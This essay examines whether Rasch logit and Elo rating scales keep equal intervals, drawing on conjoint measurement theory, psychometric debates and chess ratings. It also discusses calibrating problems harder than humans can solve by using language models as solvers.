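# Whether logit and Elo difficulty scales keep equal intervals beyond the human range

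## What logit and Elo differences mean

A logit scale places solvers and problems on the same number line. A solver's position is their ability, a problem's position is its difficulty, and the gap between the two predicts how often the solver will succeed. Testing agencies use logit scales to grade exams. Chess federations use the closely related Elo scale, on which the gap between two players predicts how they will split the points. AI researchers now place language models and benchmark questions on the same kind of scale. People routinely subtract positions on these scales, but it is not obvious that a gap of a given size means the same thing everywhere, especially at the high end, where the problems are too hard for any human and the strongest solvers rarely fail.

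### From odds to logits

The basic formula comes from a Danish statistician who wanted to describe how individual people respond to individual test items. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, gave each person a positive number θ and each item a positive number σ, and set the chance of a correct answer at

θσ / (1 + θσ)

The chance of a wrong answer is then 1 / (1 + θσ). Dividing the chance of a right answer by this gives the odds of success, θσ, which is the person's number θ times the item's number σ. Someone with twice the θ has twice the odds on every item.

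Logarithms turn the product into a subtraction. Let ability be ln θ and let difficulty be −ln σ, with a minus sign because a large σ marks an easy item. Then

ln(odds of success) = ability − difficulty

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a solver gets a problem right equal the solver's ability minus the problem's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the odds are 1 to 1. Each logit of ability above the difficulty multiplies the odds by 2.72, so a gap of one logit gives odds of 2.72 to 1 and a gap of two gives 7.39 to 1.

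Those steps look unequal in percentages. Going from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1 raises the success rate from 50% to 73%. Going from 5 to 6 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%, though failures fall from about 6.7 to 2.5 per thousand attempts. Both steps are the same size on the logit scale.

Real problems also differ in how sharply they separate strong solvers from weak ones. The two-parameter logistic model allows for this with a slope, which psychometricians call discrimination:

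ln(odds of success) = slope × (ability − difficulty)

If two problems have slopes of 0.5 and 2, a solver whose ability is two units above the difficulty of both has odds of success of 2.72 to 1 on the first and about 55 to 1 on the second. The Rasch model gives every problem the same slope, so equal gaps between ability and difficulty always give equal odds.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit the two-parameter model to language models. They point out that the scale's zero and unit can be changed without altering any predicted probability, as long as the slopes change to match. Their version also multiplies the slope by a conventional constant of 1.702, so one unit of ability on their scale is worth 1.702 logits on a problem with a slope of 1. Because units can differ between papers, they need to be checked before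 difficulty gaps are compared.

### From logits to Elo points

For contests between two players the corresponding formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Each player i has a positive strength π, and the chance that i beats j is

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The odds are the ratio of the two players' strengths, and the logit is the difference between the logarithms of those strengths. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Under this formula, if Ann's odds against Ben are 3 to 1 and Ben's against Carla are 2 to 1, then Ann's odds against Carla must be 6 to 1. Because the odds multiply, their logarithms add, which is why the players fit on a line.

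If a test question is treated as an opponent of strength 1/σ, and a correct answer as a win for the solver, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes Rasch's.

Arpad Elo's chess system, which dates from the late 1950s, is a loose adaptation of the same model, as Glickman (2025) explains in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*. For players with ratings R_i and R_j, the expected score of player i is

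1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

In Elo, a win scores 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. The Elo curve is the Rasch curve with 10 in place of e and rating differences divided by 400. Because 10 = e^(ln 10), a lead of R points is R × ln 10 / 400 logits, so one logit equals 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7 Elo points. The International Correspondence Chess Federation divides by this number in its rating algorithm (ICCF, 2025). In its worked example, a player rated 1900 meets one rated 1750. The 150-point lead is 0.864 logits, which under the Elo formula means odds of 2.37 to 1 and an expected score of 70%.

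| Gap in logits | Gap in Elo points | Odds | Success rate or expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 174 | 2.72 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 347 | 7.39 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 695 | 54.6 to 1 | 98.2% |
| 6 | 1,042 | 403 to 1 | 99.75% |

Even after conversion to logits, an Elo difference gives the odds of scoring points, whereas a difference on a test scale gives the odds of a right answer. The Elo formula therefore doesn't determine how often the stronger player wins. An expected score of 75% could come from winning three of every four games and losing the fourth, or from winning half the games and drawing the rest.

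Chess players treat the intervals as equal. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master, states the assumption in his University at Buffalo course notes, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). He defines a "class unit" as 200 points, or 1.15 logits, a gap at which the stronger player is expected to score roughly 75% (76% by the exact formula). He writes that these units have "the same 200-point width over the whole scale from beginner to champion". By that count, eleven class units separate an adult beginner from the champion, and computers are another four units above the best humans. Those four units equal 800 points, or expected-score odds of 100 to 1.

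### What kind of scale supports that arithmetic

Counting units in this way requires more than numbers in the right order. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

An ordinal scale represents only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10. The difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 8 and 9. Stretching or squeezing the intervals while keeping the order, which is called a monotone transformation, produces an equally valid scale.

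Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is on an interval scale. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and in Fahrenheit both are 18 degrees. Ratios are not preserved, because the zero on each scale is arbitrary. Sixty is twice thirty, but 60 °C is 140 °F and 30 °C is 86 °F. Length is on a ratio scale because it has a true zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

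Stevens required an interval scale to have an operation for establishing that two intervals are equal. For temperature, he named equal volumes of expansion in the thermometer. It is much less clear what the operation would be for difficulty, and a good fit between the Rasch model and the data is not enough on its own. Three problems at 1, 2 and 3 logits are evenly spaced, but raising e to each of those numbers puts them at 2.72, 7.39 and 20.1, with gaps of 4.7 and 12.7. The transformation is a natural one, since it returns the problems to the multiplicative form in which Rasch first wrote the model, and it leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The spacing is even only if one has already decided that ability and difficulty should combine by subtraction, and has chosen the logistic curve as the link function, which turns the gap between them into a probability.

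### Three things "equally far apart" can mean

Suppose three algebra problems have difficulties of 0, 2 and 4 logits. Calling the two gaps equal may mean that they are equal in log-odds. Any given solver's odds of success fall by a factor of 7.39 from the easiest problem to the middle one, and again from the middle one to the hardest. If the Rasch model is true, this holds for a schoolchild, a professor and a machine alike, and it needs no further evidence because the model defines difficulty this way.

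Elo differences have the meaning the formula gives them only if the ratings predict results well. FIDE, the world chess federation, found that its ratings had been predicting results poorly, mainly below 2000, and in March 2024 it compressed the 1000 to 2000 range into 1400 to 2000. A player rated 1000 moved to 1400, and a player rated 1500 moved to 1700. The order of players stayed the same, but a gap of 500 points became one of 300. The old ratings in that range had still ranked players in order, but the differences between them no longer meant what the formula required.

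A stronger claim is that the equal spacing is a property of the data, independent of the curve chosen to fit them. This would be true if the pattern of who outperforms whom, on which problems, fitted an additive structure so tightly that no other spacing could represent it. Luce and Tukey's theory of conjoint measurement, published in 1964, states when order alone is enough to fix the spacing. Where the pattern is looser, one could move the third algebra problem from 4 to 7 without contradicting the order of the results.

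Most people probably have neither of these in mind. When they hear that two gaps in difficulty are equal, they picture equal amounts of something outside the model, such as extra hours of work. The formula does not imply this. Even with equal gaps, the three problems might take a typical student one hour, three hours and thirty hours.

In chess, strong engines can grade moves without reference to who won. Regan plotted two such grades against Elo ratings: the share of moves on which a player played the engine's first choice, and the average value a player's moves gave away, after a scaling adjustment. In games from 2010 to 2019, the average loss plotted against rating as a nearly perfect straight line, while the matching rate curved. In games from the second half of 2024, after FIDE's correction, the matching rate was straight and the average loss bent below 1800. Regan thinks his own scaling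 formula may have caused that bend. In the University at Buffalo notes, he says he believes any telltale sign of skill should be linear in rating across the entire scale, but his plots give that belief limited support. Both grades measure the quality of play, but in neither period were both linear in rating, so which rating gaps counted as equal differences in quality depended on the grade used.

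Three problems can therefore be evenly spaced in log-odds but very unevenly spaced in hours, and the order of results can be consistent with both equal and unequal spacing.

### Where human results run out

Much of the current interest in the question comes from AI training. People can label easy problems reliably, so researchers train a model on those and test it on harder ones, hoping the method will still work when no human can supply or check the answer. To report the result properly, they want to say how much harder the test problems were than the training problems.

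*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated Rasch difficulties for six benchmarks from language models' answers. For MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, it used 12,032 questions and 4,359 models. It then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten bins of equal size, trained on one bin and tested on the others. Bins of equal size use only the order of the difficulties, so a distance of three bins is a distance in rank. It may cover half a logit in the crowded middle of a benchmark and several logits at the end. An interval scale is needed to support claims about how far training generalizes, if the unit is supposed to mean the same for school algebra and for problems no mathematician can solve.

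Anyone using these scales also has to decide whose difficulty they measure. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty estimates with human-oriented measures such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps, and mostly found weak rank correlations. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the correlation for answer length on MMLU-Pro was −0.28. Questions that are hard for language models are often not the ones a person would consider hard.

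The human range is the part of a difficulty scale where some people succeed and some fail. Everyone solves the problems below it, and nobody solves those above it, so human results don't determine where those problems sit on the scale. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition for finite strength estimates in a contest, which is that however the competitors are divided into two groups, somebody in each group must have beaten somebody in the other. A set of problems that no human who tried has solved breaks this condition. On human data alone, the best estimate of each problem's difficulty is infinite, and the data cannot show whether one is harder than another, let alone by how much.

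Machines that sometimes solve a very hard problem can link it to people's results, by the same chain of multiplied odds that linked Ann to Carla. Say a machine's odds on a middling problem are 50 times a certain person's, and its odds on a very hard problem are even. The model then gives the person odds of 1 to 50 on the hard problem, whether or not that person could ever solve it. On still harder problems, the predicted success rates soon become too low to observe. A person ten logits below a problem should solve it about once in 22,000 attempts, and a person twelve logits below, about once in 163,000. Telling those rates apart would take hundreds of thousands of independent attempts, and people remember problems they have already seen. As Takayama and Shimizu note, researchers can put the same question to a fixed language model repeatedly in separate sessions, so direct tests of the curve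 at such large differences have to use machines as the solvers.

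## How order data can yield equal intervals, and whether they do for the logit

Suppose Ben does exactly as well on an easy problem as Ann does on a medium one. Replacing Ann with Ben then exactly offsets replacing the medium problem with the easy one, so the gap between the two solvers equals the gap between the two problems. Suppose also that Ben does exactly as well on the medium problem as Ann does on a hard one. By the same reasoning, the gap between Ann and Ben equals the gap between the medium and hard problems, so the two gaps between problems are equal. This conclusion requires only knowing which success rates are higher, lower or the same, without using logits or a success curve.

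Stevens required an interval scale to have some operation for establishing that two intervals are equal, and additive conjoint measurement offers a candidate for difficulty. The physicist Norman Campbell argued in 1920 that a property allows full measurement only if there is a physical way of adding amounts of it, as there is with rods laid end to end. There is no such way of adding abilities. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published axioms under which comparisons between pairs, each consisting of, say, a solver and a problem, are enough for an interval scale. *Fundamental Measurement*, a short history on a website devoted to Rasch's methods, credits them with seeing that measurement does not depend on a physical operation. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* also credits the economist Gérard Debreu, who published in 1960.

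### The axioms and the theorem

The data form a table with a row for each solver and a column for each problem, and each cell holds that solver's success rate on that problem. The theory uses only the order of these rates, so if one is 20% and another is 40%, all that matters is that the second is higher. *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, is the standard treatment, and Ballou's *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (2009) explains how the theory applies to test scores.

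The first condition, independence, requires that if Ann outperforms Ben on one problem, she outperforms him on every problem, and that if one problem is harder than another for Ann, it is harder for everyone. This puts the solvers in a single order and the problems in a single order. Ballou notes that without independence there is not even an ordinal scale. The condition is demanding for a table that mixes people and machines. Kordi and colleagues found weak and sometimes negative correlations between model-based difficulty and human-oriented measures, which suggests that such a table would often violate it.

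Double cancellation is the condition that separates an additive scale from a mere ranking. Take three solvers a, b and c and three problems x, y and z, and write (a, x) for the success rate of solver a on problem x. The condition is:

if (a, y) ≥ (b, x) and (b, z) ≥ (c, y), then (a, z) ≥ (c, x)

To see where it comes from, suppose each solver has an ability and each problem an easiness, and that success rates rise with the sum of the two. Using the same letters for those numbers, the two premises become

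a + y ≥ b + x

b + z ≥ c + y

Adding the two inequalities gives a + y + b + z ≥ b + x + c + y. The b and y terms cancel, leaving a + z ≥ c + x. Any table that comes from adding abilities and easinesses must satisfy this inequality, whatever curve turns the sums into success rates. Easiness is difficulty with the sign reversed, so the Rasch model, which subtracts difficulty, is additive in this sense.

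Two more conditions ensure that there are enough solvers and problems. Solvability requires that if Ben does worse than Ann's rate on one problem and better on another, he equals it on some problem in between. The Archimedean condition rules out infinite gaps. If we use Ann and Ben to mark off a chain of equally spaced problems, as in the opening example, a long enough chain must pass any given problem. A finite table cannot refute either condition, because a missing problem might exist outside the table and a chain that falls short might pass the given problem if extended. Each factor must also affect the results.

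When all of this holds, there are numbers f for the solvers and g for the problems such that

(a, x) ≥ (b, y) exactly when f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(b) + g(y)

That is the representation theorem. A uniqueness theorem goes with it. Any other numbers that do the same job have the form

f′ = k·f + m and g′ = k·g + n, with k greater than zero

The zeros m and n are arbitrary, and so is the unit k, which both factors share. Equal differences stay equal when any of these change, so abilities and difficulties are both on interval scales.

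The success curve, or link function, is an output of this procedure. Once the sums are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, plotting each success rate against its sum gives the curve, which may or may not be logistic. The same reasoning applies to Elo, with opponents in place of problems.

### A table that no additive scale fits

The following success rates are invented, in per cent.

| | Hardest problem | Middle problem | Easiest problem |
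|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Solver B | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Solver C | 50 | 70 | 90 |

The values rise from left to right in every row and from top to bottom in every column, so independence holds. Solver C is the best, and the problem on the left is the hardest.

If an additive scale fit the table, B's advantage over A would have to exceed the gap between the hardest and middle problems, because B scores 25 on the hardest and A scores 20 on the middle one. C's advantage over B would have to exceed the gap between the middle and easiest problems, because C scores 70 on the middle one and B scores 65 on the easiest. Together, these imply that C's advantage over A exceeds the gap between the hardest and easiest problems, so C should score higher on the hardest problem than A does on the easiest. But C scores 50 on the hardest and A scores 60 on the easiest, so the table violates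 double cancellation and no additive scale fits it.

Even after conversion to logits, the gap between the middle and easiest problems differs by solver. It is 1.79 logits for A, 1.02 for B and 1.35 for C, but the Rasch model requires the same value for all three. Some other increasing curve could make those three numbers equal, but no such curve can also make the gap between the hardest and middle problems the same for all three solvers. The order of the cells rules that out, and every increasing curve preserves that order.

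If C had scored 62 instead of 50 on the hardest problem, and the rest of the table stayed the same, we could give the solvers abilities of 0, 3 and 8 and the problems easinesses of 0, 2 and 6. Adding each solver's ability to each problem's easiness would then give nine sums in the same order as the nine success rates.

In larger tables, an additive scale still requires independence and double cancellation, but these no longer guarantee one, because a table that passes both can still break a longer condition of the same kind, such as triple cancellation. More of these conditions apply as the number of solvers and problems grows.

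### The Rasch model as a case of the theory

Brogden (1977), in *The rasch model, the law of comparative judgment and additive conjoint measurement*, had already pointed out that, under certain assumptions, the Rasch model is a special case of Luce and Tukey's theory. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, tried the connection on data. They wrote the additive requirement as

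M(p) = ability + easiness

where p is the probability of success and M is some increasing function. Luce and Tukey left M open. If M is the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), the result is the Rasch model. If M is the inverse of the normal curve, the result is a different additive model with curves of nearly the same shape in the middle. So if the Rasch model is true, the table of true success probabilities satisfies every cancellation condition. The reverse does not follow, since a table can be additive under some other M.

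Perline and colleagues could not measure each person's probability of passing a question by asking it repeatedly, because people remember questions they have already seen. They instead grouped people by the number of questions they had got right, and used the share of each group that passed each question. That share estimates an individual's probability only if everyone with the same total has the same ability. The Rasch model justifies this assumption but other models do not, so the method depends on the model it is meant to examine.

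Their first data set came from the United States Board of Parole and covered 490 released prisoners. The "problems" were nine yes-or-no facts about each prisoner, such as having finished high school or having held a job for six months of the past two years. The second data set was Rasch's own, a 16-question intelligence subtest taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits. They ran a standard Rasch analysis on both data sets, and also a program called MONANOVA, which assumes no particular curve. It searches all increasing transformations of the success rates for the one that brings the table closest to additive. They then checked double cancellation on every combination of three rows and three columns.

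| | Parole data | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from additivity after the best transformation ("stress") | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| Violations of double cancellation, as a share of testable cases | 690 of 2,916 (24%) | 625 of 5,586 (11%) |
| Correlation of abilities, Rasch against MONANOVA | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Correlation of problem easiness, Rasch against MONANOVA | 0.985 | 0.997 |

By a rule of thumb from a neighbouring field, stress of 20% already indicates a poor fit. The double cancellation test can be run in two directions, but one passes automatically whenever the rows and columns are in order, so the violation counts cover only the other, stricter direction. Perline and colleagues concluded that an additive scale described the parole data badly and the recruits fairly well. The two scales should also share a unit, and for the recruits they nearly did. For each unit on the Rasch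 scale, MONANOVA's abilities rose by 0.93 and its easiness values by 0.92, compared with 0.86 and 0.72 for the parole data.

The recruits are the good case here, but their 11% violation rate is still higher than the 0.2% to 2.6% found in a loudness experiment that Perline and colleagues used as a baseline. Some of the 11% must be noise, because several of the groups were small, but without a significance test we can't tell how much. Later statistical checks allow for noise, including one that Domingue (2014) applied to a reading assessment in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*.

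The correlations are more surprising. MONANOVA does not assume a logistic curve and can fit any increasing one, yet it produced almost the same spacing as the Rasch model, even on the parole data, where additivity failed. This counts against the suspicion that logit spacing is purely an artefact of picking the logistic curve. Any additive scale for these tables has to have spacing close to the logit's. But the agreement is weak evidence that the tables should have an additive scale, since it was just as close where the axioms fit the data poorly.

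### Stretching the ability scale

Many psychometricians deny that any of this makes ability an interval scale. Van der Linden (1993), in *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model*, starts from the plausible premise that a change of scale removes nothing real if the model still fits the data. Suppose the Rasch model fits perfectly, with each problem's success curve drawn above a line of abilities. Stretching the line in some places and squeezing it in others changes the shape of the curves and moves the solvers along the line, but every solver keeps the same probability of success on every problem. The fit is still perfect, so Van der Linden concludes that the ability scale is only ordinal.

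How much the data determine about the scale depends on what else may change with it. If the formula must remain ability minus difficulty, run through the same logistic curve, the only possible change is to add the same constant to every ability and difficulty. If the curves may have a different common slope, the unit can change too. If they may take any shape, as Van der Linden allows, only the order is fixed. He argues that every change that preserves the fit must be allowed, even if the stretched curves have no simple formula.

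Frederic Lord had given a practical example nearly two decades earlier. Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, found in six sets of test data that harder problems tended to have steeper curves. He then replaced ability θ with a new scale ω, chosen to remove the correlation. In the version that Ballou reproduces, ω is proportional to

−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

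On the ω scale, the step from θ = 2 to θ = 3 is twice as large as the step from 0 to 1, and nearly three times as large as the step from −1 to 0. The two scales give identical predictions, and Lord saw "no firm basis for preferring the θ scale to the ω scale". If these were difficulties of problems for AI systems, the gap between the hardest training problems and the test problems could equal a gap lower down on the θ scale but be twice as large as that gap on the ω scale.

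Defenders of the interval reading reply that stretching the Rasch scale destroys the parallelism of its success curves. On the original scale, each curve is the same curve slid left or right, so the horizontal distance between any two is the same at every height. If two problems have difficulties 0 and 1, for example, solvers reach a 50% success rate on them at abilities of 0 and 1, and an 88% success rate at abilities of 2 and 3. The distance is 1 in both cases. Replacing each ability x with e^x turns the first pair of abilities into 1 and 2.72, which are 1.72 apart, and the second into 7.39 and 20.1, which are 12.7 apart. The gap between the problems now depends on the ability of the people attempting them. Levine (1968), in *Transformations Which Render Curves Parallel*, proved that under general conditions any two transformations that make a set of curves parallel differ only by a linear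 change, which is the uniqueness theorem in geometrical form.

Success curves don't have to be logistic to be made parallel. In *On the Parallelization of Trace Lines for a Certain Test Model*, Kristof (1968) studied a special class of tests and found that their curves can be made parallel in an essentially unique way if and only if they are all powers of one another. For example, one problem's success rate might be the square of another's for every solver. Such curves become parallel under a transformation other than the logit. Requiring parallel curves therefore determines one spacing for each set of data, and whether that spacing is the logit depends on the data.

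Lord stretched the scale from θ to ω because the hard problems had steeper curves, which means that the curves on θ were not parallel. The stretch removed the trend in steepness, so someone who wanted parallel curves would have had a reason to prefer ω, at least in that respect. They would have had no special reason to think that the intervals on θ were equal.

Even where the curves can be made parallel, making them parallel is a choice. Rasch's original multiplicative form fits the results just as well as the logit form, but its curves are not parallel, and problems evenly spaced in logits have equal ratios of difficulty instead of equal differences.

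Length allows the same freedom, yet nobody concludes that rulers measure only the order of lengths. One could assign each rod the number e to the power of its length. Laying rods end to end would then mean multiplying their numbers, and a physics written this way would make the same predictions. In both forms of the Rasch model, two steps in difficulty are equal if the same change of solver makes up for each. Whether to write them as equal differences or equal ratios is a matter of convention, but data could refute the claim that they are equal in this sense.

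Ballou thinks the disagreement comes partly from different ideas of what measurement is. Some psychometricians assume that ability exists as a quantity, which makes the scale's type an assumption too. Others treat ability as whatever the model defines it to be, so the scale's type hardly matters. Evidence bears on the dispute only for those who hold that the structure of the results determines the scale, which is the view behind conjoint measurement. Van der Linden's test checks only whether the model fits, and not whether solvers and problems trade off consistently, so it could only yield an ordinal scale.

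Benjamin Wright, one of Perline's co-authors, tried to meet Campbell's demand for physical addition directly. In *Rasch Model derived from Campbell Concatenation* (Wright, 1988), two people work on the same question and have to agree on an answer. Suppose one has a 75% chance of being right alone (odds of 3 to 1) and the other has an 80% chance (4 to 1). If they work independently, both are right 60% of the time and both are wrong 5% of the time, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 12 to 1. This is the product of their individual odds, and because a logit is the logarithm of the odds, the pair's logit is the sum of their individual logits.

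The arithmetic is correct, but it holds for any two independent chances, whether or not the Rasch model is true. The pair also doesn't behave like a single solver on the scale. If the two people have abilities of 1 and 2 logits, their logits on a problem of difficulty 0 sum to 3, as if the team had an ability of 3. On a problem of difficulty 1 the sum is 0 + 1 = 1, as if the team had an ability of 2. The team's log-odds fall by 2 for each added logit of difficulty, while the Rasch model requires them to fall by 1. Wright's operation adds log-odds on one problem at a time, so it doesn't show whether the gap between two solvers stays the same size from one problem to the next.

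### Intervals that come from error

Joel Michell, a psychologist and historian of measurement, accepts conjoint measurement but objects to the way psychometricians use the Rasch model in its place. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) considers one way of describing the model, in which a solver's ability varies a little from occasion to occasion because of random error, and the solver succeeds on a problem when ability plus error exceeds the difficulty. Without the error, the solver would succeed on every problem below a certain level and fail on every problem above it. A success would then show that the ability is at least as high as the difficulty, but not how much higher it is.

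All the information about intervals therefore comes from the error. A solver one unit above a problem succeeds 73% of the time and a solver two units above it succeeds 88% of the time, and the difference between those rates shows how far apart the solvers are. If the error were five times smaller, the rates would be 99.3% and 99.995%. If it were twenty times smaller, both solvers would succeed practically every time. Information about spacing decreases as solvers become more precise and disappears when they are perfectly precise. Later writers call this the Rasch paradox. Michell complains that psychometricians "derive what they want most (measures) from what they know least", namely the shape of the error distribution, which they assume to be logistic.

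He adds that a good fit does little to show that an attribute is a quantity. In an earlier experiment, he built a set of attitude statements with an order but no quantity behind them, and the responses still fitted a quantitative model almost perfectly. He also cites test questions based on Piaget's stages of child development, which fitted the Rasch model even though the stages are ordered but not quantitative. In six textbooks he checked, the authors blamed poor fit on unequal slopes or more than one ability at work, and never considered that the ability might not be a quantity.

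Michell was replying to Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who argued in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004) that any model of test results has to accommodate error. Few if any psychological tests show the error-free pattern, in which nobody who solves a hard problem misses an easier one. Borsboom and Mellenbergh pointed out that the Rasch model's curves are parallel, so it already has the additive structure Michell wanted. They admitted that nobody can test directly whether ability is a quantity, but they thought science usually works by testing assumptions jointly. Researchers test this one together with others, such as a single ability and a logistic curve, and regularly reject models that fail. Michell answered that a joint test counts only if researchers are as ready to give up the assumption that ability is a quantity as any of the others.

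Michell agrees with the other side that the cancellation conditions could establish intervals even when nobody knows the shape of the error. The conditions require success rates strictly between 0 and 100%, so there must be some error, but it doesn't have to be logistic. His objection is therefore strong against a researcher who fits a Rasch model and subtracts the difficulties, but much weaker against one whose table passes double cancellation and the longer conditions.

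Andrew Kyngdon raised a different difficulty, about the entries in the table. Luce and Tukey's axioms are about observable relations, but the Rasch model satisfies them for true success probabilities, which nobody observes. Kyngdon concluded that the model does not map a genuine set of empirical relations onto numbers, and so is not a case of conjoint measurement. Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, agreed that fitting the model does not automatically produce a conjoint scale. They held that it could in principle, depending on what one counts as an empirical relation, which they regarded as an open question in philosophy.

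Kyngdon's objection is weaker when the solvers are machines, because researchers can closely estimate a fixed language model's true success rate by running repeated sessions. Michell's objection is harder to answer. Users can usually set how much randomness goes into a language model's answers. When there is almost none, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and its success rate on most questions moves to 0 or 100%. The spacing that came from repeated attempts then disappears, even though the model is the same. Analyses that use one answer per question from thousands of models avoid this problem, but their "error" is the scatter between models of similar ability rather than the variation in one model's repeated answers.

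The paradox is still in dispute. Sijtsma and Emons, in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, hold that it arises from mixing up a formal model, ideas about how people answer questions, and the answers themselves, and that it goes away when these are kept apart. In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Stephen Humphry said that the paradox can occur if the measurement procedure is precise enough. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintains that it is genuine. The dispute makes little practical difference for solvers that hardly ever fail, because their results are close to the error-free case either way.

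### What remains at the top of the scale

The uniqueness theorem assumes a supply of solvers and problems dense enough for exact matches. Real tables are finite, and the repaired table from earlier shows how loose they can be. It had success rates of 10, 20 and 60 for solver A, 25, 40 and 65 for B, and 62, 70 and 90 for C. Here are two scales that both reproduce its order exactly:

| | Abilities of A, B, C | Easiness of hardest, middle, easiest problem | Ratio of second problem gap to first |
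|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 0, 3, 8 | 0, 2, 6 | 2 |
| Second scale | 0, 3, 22 | 0, 2, 20 | 9 |

The order of the nine cells does show which gap between problems is larger. B's lead over A is larger than the gap between the hardest and middle problems, since 25 is above 20, and smaller than the gap between the middle and easiest problems, since 40 is below 60. The second gap is therefore larger than the first, but the order would be the same whether the second gap was 2% larger or a hundred times larger.

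More solvers narrow the range. Two solvers who differ only slightly provide a smaller unit, and one can count how many of these units fit into each gap. Exact ties narrow the range further. In the simplest case, which Ballou describes, moving to the next better solver and the next harder problem always leaves the success rate unchanged, and then all the gaps are equal. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite set of comparisons determines a scale up to a linear change. But researchers can never observe an exact tie, only two success rates too close to tell apart, so in practice the data never fix the intervals exactly.

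When success is nearly certain, success rates no longer provide a usable measure of the intervals between problem difficulties. Suppose three problems have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 logits, and three solvers have abilities of 9, 10 and 11. If the Rasch model holds, the failure rates range from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 22,000. If each solver attempts each problem 100 times, there is a 57% chance that all 900 attempts succeed. Every observed success rate would then be 100%, and any spacing of the problems would fit the data.

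Such a table can't fail double cancellation either, because every comparison is between 100 and 100. A researcher also can't treat the ties as exact. In an additive scale, two solvers who are exactly tied on one problem have equal abilities and must be tied on every problem. Two language models that both score 100% on primary-school arithmetic and then score 50% and 70% on olympiad problems would break the independence condition. It is more sensible to assume that the models differ on the arithmetic by too little to detect, but then the true order of the tied cells is unknown, and a researcher can't use them to test the scale.

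Perline and colleagues met the same problem on a small scale. They dropped the eight people in the parole sample who had all nine favourable facts, because the logit of 0 or 100% is infinite and Rasch analysis gives no estimate for people with perfect scores. In the Danish data, the recruits with 14 and 15 questions right both scored 100% on the easier questions. On two groups of harder questions, those with 15 right did worse, averaging 85% and 95%, while those with 14 right averaged 91% and 100%. The two groups of recruits had only ten and seventeen members, so this reversal is probably chance, but the order was still least secure at the top of the table.

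Problems that no human can solve are as good as any others for testing the axioms, provided that several machines of different strength sometimes solve them and sometimes fail. Humans fail all of these problems, so their results add nothing to the test. Carrying a unit of difficulty up from the human range therefore requires a chain of solvers. Suppose that only success rates between 5% and 95% are precise enough to use. Two solvers one logit apart then both have usable rates on problems spanning just under five logits. Harder problems require a stronger pair, which researchers have to calibrate against the old one on problems where all four solvers sometimes fail. The chain ends with the strongest solvers available. On problems that every one of them nearly always solves, the order of results no longer constrains the intervals, and any spacing there comes from weaker solvers or from the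 logistic curve.

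## Comparing two problems independently of who solves them

A difficulty scale that extends beyond the human range has to combine results from different groups of solvers, so the measured gap between two problems must not depend on which group attempted them. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. His model has it exactly, which can be proved with a little algebra.

### How ability cancels

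Give problems A and B to a solver, and set aside every case in which the solver gets both right or both wrong. In the remaining cases the solver got only A right or only B right. If success on one problem doesn't change the solver's chance on the other, then

P(only A) = P(A right) × P(B wrong)

P(only B) = P(B right) × P(A wrong)

Dividing P(only A) by P(only B) gives the solver's odds on A divided by the solver's odds on B. Under the Rasch model this is

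e^(ability − difficulty of A) / e^(ability − difficulty of B) = e^(difficulty of B − difficulty of A)

If problem B is one logit harder than problem A, then among solvers who solve exactly one of the two, 2.72 times as many solve A as solve B. This ratio holds whatever the solvers' abilities, because ability cancels out of it. The table shows the calculation for difficulties of 0 and 1.

| Solver's ability | Solves only A | Solves only B | Ratio before rounding | Solves exactly one |
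|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 13.4% | 2.72 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 4.2% | 2.72 | 15.5% |
| 6 | 0.67% | 0.25% | 2.72 | 0.91% |

Strong solvers give the same ratio as weak ones, but they rarely get exactly one of the two problems right, so estimating the ratio takes far more of them.

The independence assumption applies to one solver at a time. Across a population, success on A and success on B can be highly correlated because some people are better at both. In his 1961 paper, Rasch extended the argument from pairs of problems to whole tests. Among solvers with the same number of right answers, the chance of each pattern of right and wrong answers depends only on the difficulties, so the total score can replace the unknown ability.

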